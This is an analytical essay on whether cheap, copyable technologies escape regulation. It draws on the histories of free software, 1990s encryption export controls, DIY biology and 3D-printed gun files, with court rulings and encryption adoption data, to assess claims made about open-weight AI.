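# Liberation through technology: the track record of the argument in computing and biotechnology, and what it implies for widely distributed AI

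## The argument and the four movements that made it

The liberation argument is that mass access to a technology makes it impossible or unnecessary to govern. Governance here means the laws, regulators, courts, professional rules and company policies that limit how people make or use a technology. Activists made the argument about software in the 1980s, encryption in the 1990s, laboratory biology from 2008 and firearms from 2013. Supporters of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, now appeal to that history.

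According to the argument, when a technology becomes cheap, nearly everyone gets it. Nobody can then take it back, especially if it is a file that people can copy for free, so rules about it fail or turn out to have been unnecessary.

Any step in this argument can fail. A tool may be cheap and still take years of practice to use. A file may be on a million laptops and still be useless without a material that only two companies sell. The last step also doesn't follow from the one before it. No government could collect every kitchen knife, but stabbing people is still illegal and the police still catch people who do it. A government needs a point of control, meaning a person, firm, machine or material that a use of the technology depends on and that the government can regulate.

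### Four movements

Free software came first. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced in 1983 that he would write a complete operating system, called GNU, and give it away. Stallman (1985) asked others to help in *The GNU Manifesto*. He wanted users to be free to run, study, change and share their software. The later term "open source" covers largely the same software, with less of the politics. Stallman and Eben Moglen, the movement's best-known lawyer, also predicted how free software would affect the companies that owned programs.

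The cypherpunks organised around a mailing list in 1992. Elon University, which keeps a database of early predictions about the internet, describes the members as cryptographers, privacy advocates and digital anarchists, and names Eric Hughes, Tim May and John Gilmore as founders. They wanted ordinary people to have encryption that no eavesdropper, including a government, could break. Hughes listed the tools in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in March 1993: cryptography, anonymous mail forwarding, digital signatures and electronic money. The cypherpunks planned to write the software and publish it without waiting for anyone's permission. May, whose own manifesto forecast untraceable markets, admitted in a Wired interview that year, logged by Elon University, that his side would lose a public vote, but he didn't think it mattered because "it will be done technologically."

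DIY biology, laboratory work done outside universities, companies and government institutes, became a movement on 24 May 2008, when about 25 people met in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mac Cowell, who founded the group DIYbio.org with Jason Bobe, asked whether it could be "the Homebrew Computer Club of biology", after the 1970s hobbyists' club that helped start the personal computer industry. *About DIYbio.org*, the group's own history, records talk of backyard DNA extraction and of $10 machines for PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. Cowell wanted biotechnology to become as familiar as cooking. The physicist Freeman Dyson and the programmer Meredith Patterson made larger forecasts for the same tools.

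Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, applied the idea to firearms. In May 2013 his group, Defense Distributed, posted online the files for a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. Wilson expected downloadable guns to make gun control unworkable.

### What they claimed

People in these movements rarely separated the things they were claiming, so it helps to do it for them.

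The impossibility claim is that nobody can enforce rules once the technology has spread. Hughes put it most briefly: "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". We can test this by checking whether people's behaviour changed when governments tried to enforce a rule.

The needlessness claim is that rules add nothing because users protect and correct themselves. Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, wrote of wrongs online that "we will identify them and address them by our means". The test is how much harm occurred where there were no outside rules, and who dealt with it.

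The dispersal claim is that power moves from states and companies to individuals. The best short summary comes from two opponents, Barbrook and Cameron, who described it in *The Californian Ideology* as the belief that information technologies make individuals stronger and freer and "radically reduce the power of the nation-state".

If everyone had unbreakable encryption and three companies ran all the messaging services, the impossibility claim would be true, at least for reading messages, but the dispersal claim would be false.

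Barlow also told governments "You have no moral right to rule us". This is a claim about legitimacy, which no event could confirm or refute. Writers easily slide between saying that governments cannot control technology and saying that they have no right to. Publishers Weekly's review of *Cyberlibertarianism*, by the literary scholar David Golumbia, quotes his definition of the term as the view that digital technology "is or should be beyond the oversight of democratic governments". The historical record can settle whether technology is beyond their oversight, but not whether it should be.

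Several founders did not hold the strong version of the argument. Stallman's method, for example, depends on the state. He relied on copyleft, a licence condition that anyone who distributes a modified program must pass on the same freedoms, which works because courts enforce copyright. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes the distribution terms as "a legal instrument" and gives the example of a programmer who improves a free program at work. The employer would like to sell the result as its own product, but usually gives way on learning that this would be illegal. An older copy of the GNU Project page says more bluntly, "we use copyright to guarantee their freedom".

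DIYbio.org counts a code of ethics as part of its founding mission. That description is recent, and members drafted the first codes only in 2011, but a group that wants a code of ethics doesn't think access alone will solve every problem.

Hughes seems to have held the impossibility claim for cryptography without promising that government in general would wither. He wanted privacy, which he defined as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world", and he wrote that it "must be part of a social contract" because it extends only as far as other people cooperate. This is a much milder position than May's, but the same text includes the line about systems that nobody can shut down and the remark that laws against cryptography reach only to a nation's border.

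### Barlow's declaration

All of these claims appear in one short text, John Perry Barlow's "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". Barlow, a former Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil-liberties group. On 8 February 1996, the US president signed a telecommunications act that made indecent speech online a crime. Barlow, who was at the World Economic Forum in Davos, wrote the declaration the same day and emailed it out with a request to pass it on. People copied it onto tens of thousands of websites, according to Quartz's 2016 retrospective, *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*.

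Barlow opened by claiming that governments had neither the right to rule the internet nor any "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He argued that cyberspace lies within no country's borders and that its users may live under many jurisdictions. Legal ideas of property, identity and movement rest on matter, he wrote, and "there is no matter here". He added that nobody can keep order among online identities by physical force, because they have no bodies, and that people can copy whatever the mind creates "infinitely at no cost". He listed seven countries, including China and the United States, that were putting up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace", and conceded that the posts might work "for a small time".

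He expected a new social contract to emerge from ethics, enlightened self-interest and the common good, and to take the place of government. He thought the Golden Rule was the only law that all the internet's cultures would generally recognise.

Near the end of his declaration, Barlow called virtual selves immune to government "even as we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This concedes a great deal, because a government that may rule bodies can jail or fine people for what their virtual selves did. It can also act against the firm that carries their messages, which has offices, cables and a bank account.

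In June 1997 the US Supreme Court found the rules that had provoked Barlow unconstitutional and struck them down. Failed police enforcement was not the reason, so the episode is weak evidence for the impossibility claim, though it is pretty good evidence for the value of constitutional courts.

### The early replies

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, conceded more to Barlow than one might expect from a critic. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) argued that four constraints regulate behaviour. Law punishes people after the fact, social norms work through a community's disapproval, and markets work through price. The fourth, architecture, is the constraint of the built world, such as a wall that nobody can see through. On the internet, the architecture is code, the software and hardware that set the terms of access.

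Lessig's example was pornography. The law forbids shops to sell it to children, most sellers disapprove of such sales, and children have little money. These constraints all depend on architecture, because a child in a shop can't easily hide being a child. On the internet of 1995, which Lessig called Net95, anyone could hide their age, so the same laws and norms could not work. Lessig agreed that Net95 was "essentially unregulable".

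Lessig denied that it would stay that way. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and go online anonymously, while Harvard required users to register the machine first and could trace what each one did. Both networks ran on the same basic internet protocols, but their administrators had chosen to run them differently. Lessig argued that "the net has no nature", and that a government that cannot control users directly can put pressure on the people who write the code. He pointed to an FBI proposal of November 1997 that would have required makers of encryption products to build in a way for investigators to read messages.

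Two campus networks show that an internet with identity checks is possible, but not that a government could impose one on the public. Lessig granted that hackers might choose whether to obey the code, but set them aside because "hackers are special". This may be the weakest point in his case. The cypherpunks planned for hackers to write tools that everyone else could download, and if that works, other people can choose whether to obey the code too.

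Eight years later, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu had actual cases to work with. *Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) recounts the 1990s idea that the internet might free people from government, and how governments reasserted themselves. Movius (2007), in a review also titled *Who Controls the Internet?*, describes the mechanism as coercion and control over local intermediaries, the firms inside a country that users depend on.

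Yahoo is the standard example. It ran an auction site from California where people sold Nazi memorabilia, a trade French law forbids. In 2000 a French tribunal forced Yahoo to suppress the items in France. Although the internet had no borders in Barlow's sense, Yahoo was a large company that did business in many countries and could not ignore their courts.

Goldsmith acknowledged a limit to this argument in a commentary on the ruling. Against a foreign site with no presence in France, the state "can do nothing directly" and has to go after French users, internet providers or payment firms. He also told Greg Ross of American Scientist Online that virus writing and phishing are "hard for any institution to stop on a global basis". So the book's case is strong for companies and ordinary users but much weaker for small, determined actors offshore. By 2006, even sympathisers had doubts about the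 1990s predictions. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduced a debate that year with Barlow among the commentators, remarked that much of the decade's prophesying now seemed "a triumph of Utopian hope over hard reality".

Other critics focused more on the dispersal claim, some of them before Barlow. The political theorist Langdon Winner criticized talk of a "computer revolution" in 1984, in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*. Monoskop's *Richard Barbrook* dates Barbrook and Andy Cameron's essay to September 1995, so it can't be a reply to the declaration, though people often read the two together. Barbrook and Cameron described a West Coast creed that mixed hippie anarchism with free-market economics, and they used the history of computing to argue against it. The US government paid for almost all of the internet's first twenty years. IBM built its first programmable digital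 computer after the Defense Department asked for one.

This is a good argument against the claim that free markets built the internet. It has little bearing on enforcement, because a government can pay for a technology and still lose control of it.

Winner's later essay bears more directly on who gained. Winner (1997), in *Cyberlibertarian myths and the prospects for community*, criticised a 1994 manifesto called the Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age, which declared that "Government does not own cyberspace, the people do." Fernhout (2010), in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*, reposted passages from the essay to a discussion group. In them, Winner found that "the people" meant private owners, and that these owners were very large communications firms, which the manifesto wanted to let collaborate instead of compete. Disney was then merging with ABC, and Time Warner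 with Turner Broadcasting, and Winner asked what had happened to the predicted collapse of large, centralised structures. These mergers don't prove that individuals gained nothing from computers, but he was asking for the right kind of evidence.

### How to score a prediction

Most arguments about this history go wrong because people score predictions from memory. Scoring a prediction fairly requires recording the dated text, the observable event it implies, any deadline the author gave, the outcome, and a verdict of true, partly true, false or too vague to judge.

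"Partly true" means that the event happened only for some people, in some places or for a while. "Too vague" means that supporters and critics could each claim the same outcome. Barlow's description of cyberspace as thought "arrayed like a standing wave in the web of our communications" is too vague in this sense. Quartz read it as a far-sighted sketch of social networks, which it may be, but it would have fitted almost any outcome.

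Many of these predictions have no deadline, so their authors could always say they haven't come true yet. The fair course is to score them on the evidence up to 2026 and accept that a verdict may change. If a prediction came true for a reason other than the one its author gave, the outcome doesn't support the author's reasoning, which is why the Supreme Court's ruling does little for Barlow. Predictions of disaster by officials and critics should also be judged by the harm that occurred, however plausible the scenarios sounded.

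Here is the rule applied to Barlow, and to one forecast of Lessig's.

| Dated text | Observable | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow, 1996: governments have no enforcement methods to fear | Courts and police fail to change what people and firms do online | None | Yahoo obeyed a French tribunal; governments prosecuted software and music pirates | False |
| Barlow, 1996: national "guard posts" will soon stop working | China and the other named states can no longer filter what comes in | "A small time" | A decade later Goldsmith told Ross that China was "proving the opposite point"; China still filters | False for China |
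| Barlow, 1996: users will deal with wrongs by their own means | Online communities contain fraud and abuse without the police | None | Rating systems reward good conduct, as Quartz noted; eBay came to rely on the FBI against fraud, as Goldsmith and Wu recount | Partly true |
| Barlow, 1996: a "civilization of the Mind" will arise | None | None | None that could count against it | Too vague |
| Lessig, 1998: "we will have passports in cyberspace" | Online services demand proof of identity | None | Facebook insisted on real identities; much of the web still asks for nothing | Partly true |

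### Four famous cases

Free software, encryption, amateur biology and printed guns are the cases that everybody cites, but they are a biased sample because their fame is related to their outcomes. A technology that a government quietly contained, or that never became cheap, leaves behind no movement and no anniversary articles, so the sample favours technologies that spread. Selection also works against the advocates. People remember the boldest manifestos, and bold predictions fail more often than cautious ones, so the advocates probably look worse than they would if someone had collected everything they wrote.

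Amateur radio was a cheap technology in many hands that the state governed anyway, but it rarely comes up in these debates. In the 1910s thousands of American amateurs had home-built transmitters, and Congress responded in 1912 by licensing the operators and confining them to a narrow part of the spectrum. Goldsmith told Ross that people had already made every claim about the internet's challenge to government when they discussed the printing press and the telegraph. A proper sample would include the printing press, the telegraph, and dozens of less prominent technologies.

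The four cases are also not independent. Cowell modelled his group on a computer club, and the movements shared slogans, so where all four agree, they may be repeating one idea. A count such as "three out of four" is therefore useless for estimating the odds for a fifth technology. A single case can still refute a claim that rules always fail, or that they always hold, and its details can show which step failed and why.

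## Publishing code that governments wanted to restrict

The claim that restriction is impossible should be strongest for software, because a file costs nothing to copy, needs no raw material and crosses a border in seconds. The US government tried to restrict encryption programs in the 1990s and designs for 3D-printed guns from 2013. Anyone can still find both online, but the rules on gun files remain, while most of those on encryption have been lifted.

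### Why nobody can recall a file

Suppose people have saved 1,000 copies of a file, and the authorities delete each copy with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.004%. On average ten copies survive, and the owner of any one of them can make another thousand. At the same deletion rate, the authorities would delete every copy 90% of the time if there were 10 copies, and about 37% of the time if there were 100. To have even odds of deleting all 1,000, they would need to delete each copy with probability 0.9993.

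The weak assumption here is that each copy would be deleted independently of the others. If one company's servers hold all 1,000 copies, a single court order can cover them all, and the chance of deleting every copy goes back up to 99%. That chance depends on how many holders the authorities would have to reach separately.

A file can also survive without being easy to get. Ten copies on ten forgotten hard drives are not much use to somebody who doesn't know whose drives they are. The calculation is only about whether a file still exists somewhere, while most rules are meant to control how many people can easily get it or what they do with it.

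### Ciphers as munitions

During the Cold War the United States put encryption on its Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Americans could use any cipher at home, but they needed a licence to export one from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency. From 1992 officials readily approved exports of mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. The browser company Netscape gave American customers 128-bit keys and most foreigners 40-bit ones. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations to try every key and read a message from the export version in eight days.

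Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, had already ignored the limit. Early in 1991 a Senate bill included language urging companies to make sure the government could read messages. Zimmermann hurried to finish Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, before the bill could pass. Friends posted it to American discussion groups that June, and people abroad soon had it too. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without filing charges or giving a reason.

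By the mid-1990s, US export rules for cryptography had started to look silly. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not of a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

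In April 1993 the Clinton administration also announced its own encryption product, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Each chip had a unique key, and two agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call the chip sent a 128-bit block of data, from which investigators with both halves could recover the key to that call. The receiving chip worked only if the block passed a 16-bit checksum, a short number used to check whether data is intact.

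Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, noticed in 1994 that the Clipper chip's 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore feed the chip random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on Blaze's test hardware. The chip would then encrypt as normal, but an investigator who opened the block would find nonsense. This was worse for the plan than a broken cipher, because users could have the government's strong encryption without giving the government access. The wait made the trick impractical for most phone calls, but not for stored files or email. Clipper would probably have failed anyway, since hardly anyone outside government wanted to buy a phone designed to be wiretapped.

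Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote a cipher called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued on free-speech grounds. He won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the rehearing then became moot (Krause, 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*).

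The dispute became moot because the government had changed the rules. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's looser export controls. In 1998 it freed products with 56-bit keys for export, a few months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built a machine for under $250,000 that cracked such a key in 56 hours. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products of any strength to most of the world after a single review. It also let anyone post encryption source code for free download if they emailed officials the web address.

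### What the controls achieved all the same

For most of a decade, American export controls weakened the encryption of millions of people who had never heard of them. Hughes's remark that such laws stop at the border was right about possession, since no American licence rule could stop a Norwegian from hosting PGP. But most people abroad didn't look for PGP and used the same browser or office software as everybody else, which usually came from an American company that obeyed the law. In 1996 Lotus agreed to ship an export edition of Notes that gave the NSA 24 bits of each 64-bit key, leaving the agency only 40 to guess.

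The effects lasted well beyond 2000, because programmers had built the weak export options into the protocol that secures web connections and rarely removed them. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption. The website sends back a 512-bit key, the old export limit for that type of cipher, and a bug makes the browser accept it. The attacker can then break the key within hours, using about $100 of rented cloud computing, and impersonate the site. Early scans suggested that about a third of encrypted websites would offer such a key, including the NSA's public website, which the researchers used for their demonstration.

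Logjam followed in May 2015. It exploited Diffie–Hellman, a different method of agreeing keys, which relies on a large prime number that many servers can share. After a week of calculations for one 512-bit prime, the researchers needed about a minute to break any connection that used it. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime.

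No one has documented mass theft through either attack, but both show that a control can have large effects long after it has failed at its stated purpose. In this case, the control made Americans less safe as well.

### Why the government gave way

The controls lasted nine years after PGP got out in 1991, so copying alone did not defeat them. The changes in between were mostly commercial. Banks and shops wanted to do business online and needed encryption that customers would trust. American software firms complained that they were losing foreign sales to competitors with no such limits, and a 1999 survey led from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. By that year, more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

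Copying did help the companies, because it gave them their best argument, which was that the rule hurt only the firms that obeyed it, since foreigners could get around it with a free download. Bernstein's lawsuit mattered too. The White House announced the final loosening four months after he won his appeal, and officials may have wanted to avoid a worse defeat. We can't tell from the timing how much each pressure contributed, but the cypherpunks had powerful allies with money at stake.

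### The gun files

Defense Distributed, Cody Wilson's group, posted the files for its plastic pistol, the Liberator, on 5 May 2013. Three days later the State Department wrote to Wilson, relying on the arms-export law it had once used against encryption. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, officials demanded that he take down the files for the pistol and nine other printable components. They reasoned that posting a file where foreigners can download it counts as exporting it.

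By then, according to Motherboard, people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. Wilson took them down, but said removing all such data from public access "might be an impossible standard". According to Smithsonian Magazine, the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay told reporters that it had never removed anything under outside pressure and never would. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, Davis (2016) acknowledged that all of the files were still circulating on the site more than three years later.

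Small Arms Defense Journal repeats the group's claim of "hundreds of thousands" of downloads within days, while its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, write of "millions of downloads" for everything it posted in 2012–2013 and 2018. Both figures come from the group itself, which has an interest in large numbers, and downloads don't measure how many people have the files or how many guns were made. This uncertainty hardly affects the arithmetic above, because even one independent copy for every hundred early downloads would make 1,000.

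The old files had already spread, but the letter and the threat of prosecution kept Defense Distributed, the best-known publisher, from adding to them for five years. The group asked the State Department to rule on its files and, Lawfare reports, officials found that six of the original ones needed a licence. Davis noted that the group had posted no new files since the letter, although it wanted to release several. These included instructions for the Ghost Gunner, its desktop milling machine, which cuts an untraceable metal receiver (the part of a rifle that US law treats as the firearm).

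Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the rule while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused in 2016. Judge Davis wrote for the majority that national security outweighed even a very strong constitutional interest, and did not decide whether the files were speech. The majority also saw the permanence of publication as a reason to act beforehand, though activists cite it as a reason to give up on rules. If the group posted its files and later lost, they would stay online essentially forever, whereas if it waited and later won, it would only have lost time.

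In June 2018 the Trump administration reversed the government's position and settled the case, agreeing to let the group publish and paying almost $40,000 of its legal costs. The files went back up in late July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and on 31 July a federal judge there blocked the settlement's permission to publish. The coalition soon grew to 20 attorneys general, by Everytown for Gun Safety's count. In November 2019 the Seattle court threw out the permission because officials had never properly explained why files they had called dangerous for five years were now harmless. The administration tried again in 2020 by moving most civilian guns to the Commerce Department's list, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that courts could not review that choice. But the Commerce rules also require a licence to post a file that a machine can use directly to make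 a gun.

New Jersey went further, and in July 2018 its attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents. According to Krause, the company took the files down and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards from August to November. That November, the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey without a gun manufacturer's licence. Krause also reports that when the company resumed online distribution in 2020, it turned away visitors from outside the United States and those in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. Wilson had set out to make gun control unworkable, but his company was now applying New Jersey's law at its own expense.

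The company fought that law in court for years, much of that time over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of the company's complaint, and the company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. New Jersey first declined to respond, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the justices requested a response, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices had not yet announced whether they would take the case. The Court's main ghost-gun ruling, *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, let federal regulators treat some parts kits as firearms but did not concern files.

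### Is code speech?

People often sum up the encryption fight by saying that the courts declared code to be speech. The record is messier.

| Ruling | Code | Did the court treat it as speech? | Fate of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit, 1999 | Encryption source code | Yes, as cryptographers use it | Struck down, but the court withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Encryption source code | Yes, all source code | Returned to the lower court undecided |
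| *Corley*, Second Circuit, 2001 | A program that unlocks DVDs | Yes, between programmers | Upheld |
| *Defense Distributed*, Fifth Circuit, 2016 | Gun files | Not decided | Left in force |
| *Defense Distributed*, Third Circuit, 2026 | Gun files | Only if someone uses it to express ideas, which the company had not shown | Left in force |

None of these appeals courts struck down a restriction on code in a ruling that still stands. Even if a court accepts that code is speech, a government may restrict it if it has a good enough reason. The judges in *Corley* accepted that programmers communicate through code, but they upheld the ban on posting the DVD program because the ban was aimed at what the program does.

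The early judges started from the fact that programmers read code. Humans write and read source code, which a computer translates into object code to run it. The *Bernstein* majority relied on evidence that cryptographers publish source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. In *Junger*, where a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for teaching, the court didn't ask for such evidence. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

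Krause rejected that comparison. Playing or composing music is always expressive, she wrote, but code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who noted that kicking someone in the shins communicates the idea very well, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. She argued that a court should consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys, and that "purely functional code" gets no protection.

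Blackman and Flores reply that Krause applies the test at the wrong stage. They argue that the First Amendment covers code that communicates from the start, as in *Junger*, and that the code's practical function should matter only when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. They add that a design file does nothing by itself, because someone still has to supply a printer, materials and judgement. The objection is serious because Krause's test requires the publisher to prove that its code is expressive before the government has to justify anything, and judges may be poor at telling an engineer's drawing from a machine's instructions.

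But the 2026 ruling is narrow, because Defense Distributed had listed file types without explaining which ones a printer could use or what ideas they conveyed, and had turned down a chance to add those details. A designer who showed that other designers study, criticise and modify such files might pass the test, since similar evidence persuaded the judges in *Bernstein*. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even judged that the decision had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided judges find it expressive enough.

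### Do controls on copyable information always fail?

Many engineers who lived through the 1990s think so. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Muffett describes seeing first-hand how attempts to control the source code of AT&T's Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films all failed. He concludes that regulation cannot protect a technological lead and that openness eventually wins.

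His own account of Unix supports a different conclusion. Universities passed the code around for about twenty years in defiance of AT&T's licences, but Unix stayed proprietary throughout. It lost its position when Linux, a free system that volunteers had written from scratch, became good enough to replace it. The leaked copies had much less to do with AT&T's defeat. Music doesn't fit his conclusion well either. The record companies never got rid of the copies, but after they shut down the file-sharing service Napster in 2001, most listeners eventually moved to licensed streaming, which was easier.

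The lesson holds for possession, since nobody stopped a determined person from getting PGP in 1992 or the Liberator files in 2014, and the arithmetic suggests that nobody could have. But a rule can still slow people down, as the 40-bit limit did to most of the world's web users and the 2013 letter did to Defense Distributed. It can also label an item as controlled, so that firms with something to lose stop handling it and the item ends up on sites like The Pirate Bay. Having to look there delays a committed downloader by a few minutes, but it probably puts off many people who are merely curious.

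Punishing people for using published code is a separate matter. The United States never banned the domestic use of encryption, so we can't learn from the 1990s whether such a ban would have worked. With guns made from digital files, the police can charge someone for making or firing the weapon, wherever the file came from.

The two histories also differ in who wanted the rules gone. No industry has lobbied for gun files as software companies did for encryption, and banks don't need the files to do business, as they did encryption. Gun files are as easy to copy as PGP was, yet thirteen years after the Liberator they are still subject to federal licensing and a state criminal law. This suggests that easy copying is not enough to defeat a rule.

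Export law also works differently when the public has no copies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. These were closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

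## Encryption for everyone and the surveillance that remained

More than three billion people now use WhatsApp, which encrypts their messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. The cypherpunks spent the 1990s trying to give everyone encryption this strong, and they expected it to weaken governments. Encryption closed off one way of monitoring people, but governments had several others.

### What the encryption hides

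With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and receiver's devices can decrypt a message. The devices need a shared secret key, but they have to agree on it over a line that other people may be listening to. Diffie–Hellman, the method that the Logjam attack targets, lets them do this without revealing the key.

Suppose everyone knows the prime number 23 and the base 5. Alice's phone picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. Bob's phone does the same with the secret number 15 and sends 19. Alice's phone then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob's raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs one of the secret numbers to calculate the key. Anyone could find the secret numbers in this example by trial and error, but with a well-chosen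 prime of 600 digits, no published method comes close to finding them. Messaging apps mostly use a variant that replaces ordinary numbers with points on a curve.

This protects a message on its way between the phones. An investigator who can't read it there has other places to look.

| Information | Does end-to-end encryption hide it? | Where an investigator can look |
|---|---|---|
| Words, pictures and calls in transit | Yes | Nowhere along the route |
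| Who contacted whom, and when | No | The messaging company or phone network |
| Messages stored on a phone | No, because the phone has to display them | A seized or hacked phone, or the other person's |
| Online backups | Only with separate encryption | The company that stores them |
| Searches, purchases and locations | No | The companies that collect them |

Contact records alone can reveal a lot about a person. For *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) collected call and text logs, without content, from more than 800 volunteers. One volunteer had contacted a cardiology group, a drugstore and the hotline for a heart-rhythm monitor, so the researchers could guess the illness.

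Companies differ in how much metadata they keep. When a US grand jury demanded records from the messaging app Signal in 2016, its developers could supply only the dates when the user opened the account and last connected. According to an FBI guide from January 2021, WhatsApp could report every 15 minutes whom a suspect was messaging.

### Narayanan's verdict

The journalist Steven Levy subtitled his 2001 history of the fight over encryption *How the Code Rebels Beat the Government, Saving Privacy in the Digital Age*. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2013) agreed that the rebels had beaten the government, but thought their victory had done "miserably little to save privacy".

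His explanation starts with the incentives to use encryption. When someone shops online, the buyer, the shop and the bank all want to keep the card number from thieves. Narayanan called this use of encryption crypto-for-security, and it worked well enough to make online commerce possible. With crypto-for-privacy, one side often wants to hide something that the other wants to know, as when a website makes money from its visitors' data.

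Narayanan thought the cypherpunks failed to remake society through encryption because few people wanted that. Democratic governments rest roughly on the consent of the governed, so there is little demand for tools that would upset the arrangement. The more modest aim, which he called Pragmatic Crypto, was to keep about as much privacy online as people had before their lives went digital. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2* (2013), he denied that lack of demand explained its failure.

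He blamed more mundane problems. He had led a project at Stanford that alerted two friends when they were near each other, without revealing their locations to the provider or other users. He couldn't see how anyone would advertise it, since the claim that a location service never learns your location sounds like a lie. Programmers made mistakes, and he cited a 2009 study that found a textbook flaw in 11 popular web services. Companies profited from reusing personal data, which is roughly what Pragmatic Crypto would prevent. People trusted firms like Google more than cryptographers assumed, and worried more about employers, stalkers and nosy neighbours.

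Encryption software was also hard to use. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested PGP 5.0, a commercial version of Zimmermann's program with an attractive interface, on 12 people who already used email. Each played a political campaign volunteer who had to send a secret to the rest of the team in a signed and encrypted message. Only four managed it within 90 minutes, and three emailed the secret unencrypted. Seven at some point encrypted it with their own public key instead of their colleagues' keys, which meant that only the sender could read the message.

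In a sample of only 12 people, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%. But later tests had similar results. In 2015, researchers at Brigham Young University asked 20 people, working in pairs, to exchange secure email with Mailvelope, a newer program based on PGP. One of the ten pairs succeeded, according to SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study*.

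### Encryption that nobody had to switch on

Narayanan wrote that consumers would never adopt encryption unless managing the keys became "completely invisible". Messaging companies achieved this with apps that create the user's keys and fetch other people's, without the user having to understand the process. Apple had built end-to-end encryption into iMessage in 2011, WhatsApp finished adding it for a billion users in April 2016, and Meta made it the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023.

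Encryption spread across the web too, helped by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that has given websites free security certificates since 2015. Google reported in October 2025 that the encrypted share of Chrome page loads had risen from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and had stayed there.

The web figures are weak evidence against Narayanan's verdict. An encrypted connection keeps eavesdroppers out, but the website still receives everything the user sends. Amazon, for example, still learns what a shopper buys. Web encryption is therefore mostly crypto-for-security, which Narayanan had already called a success.

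Messaging is a much better counterexample, because WhatsApp's encryption stops the company from reading the private conversations it carries. Narayanan was right about the keys, but he was wrong to think that only regulation was strong enough to realign companies' incentives, and to doubt that public-relations pressure would do it. Part 2 appeared in the May/June 2013 issue of its journal, and that June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, began leaking documents about the agency's surveillance. Technology companies wanted to show customers that they weren't helping the agency, so they adopted encryption without a regulator forcing them to.

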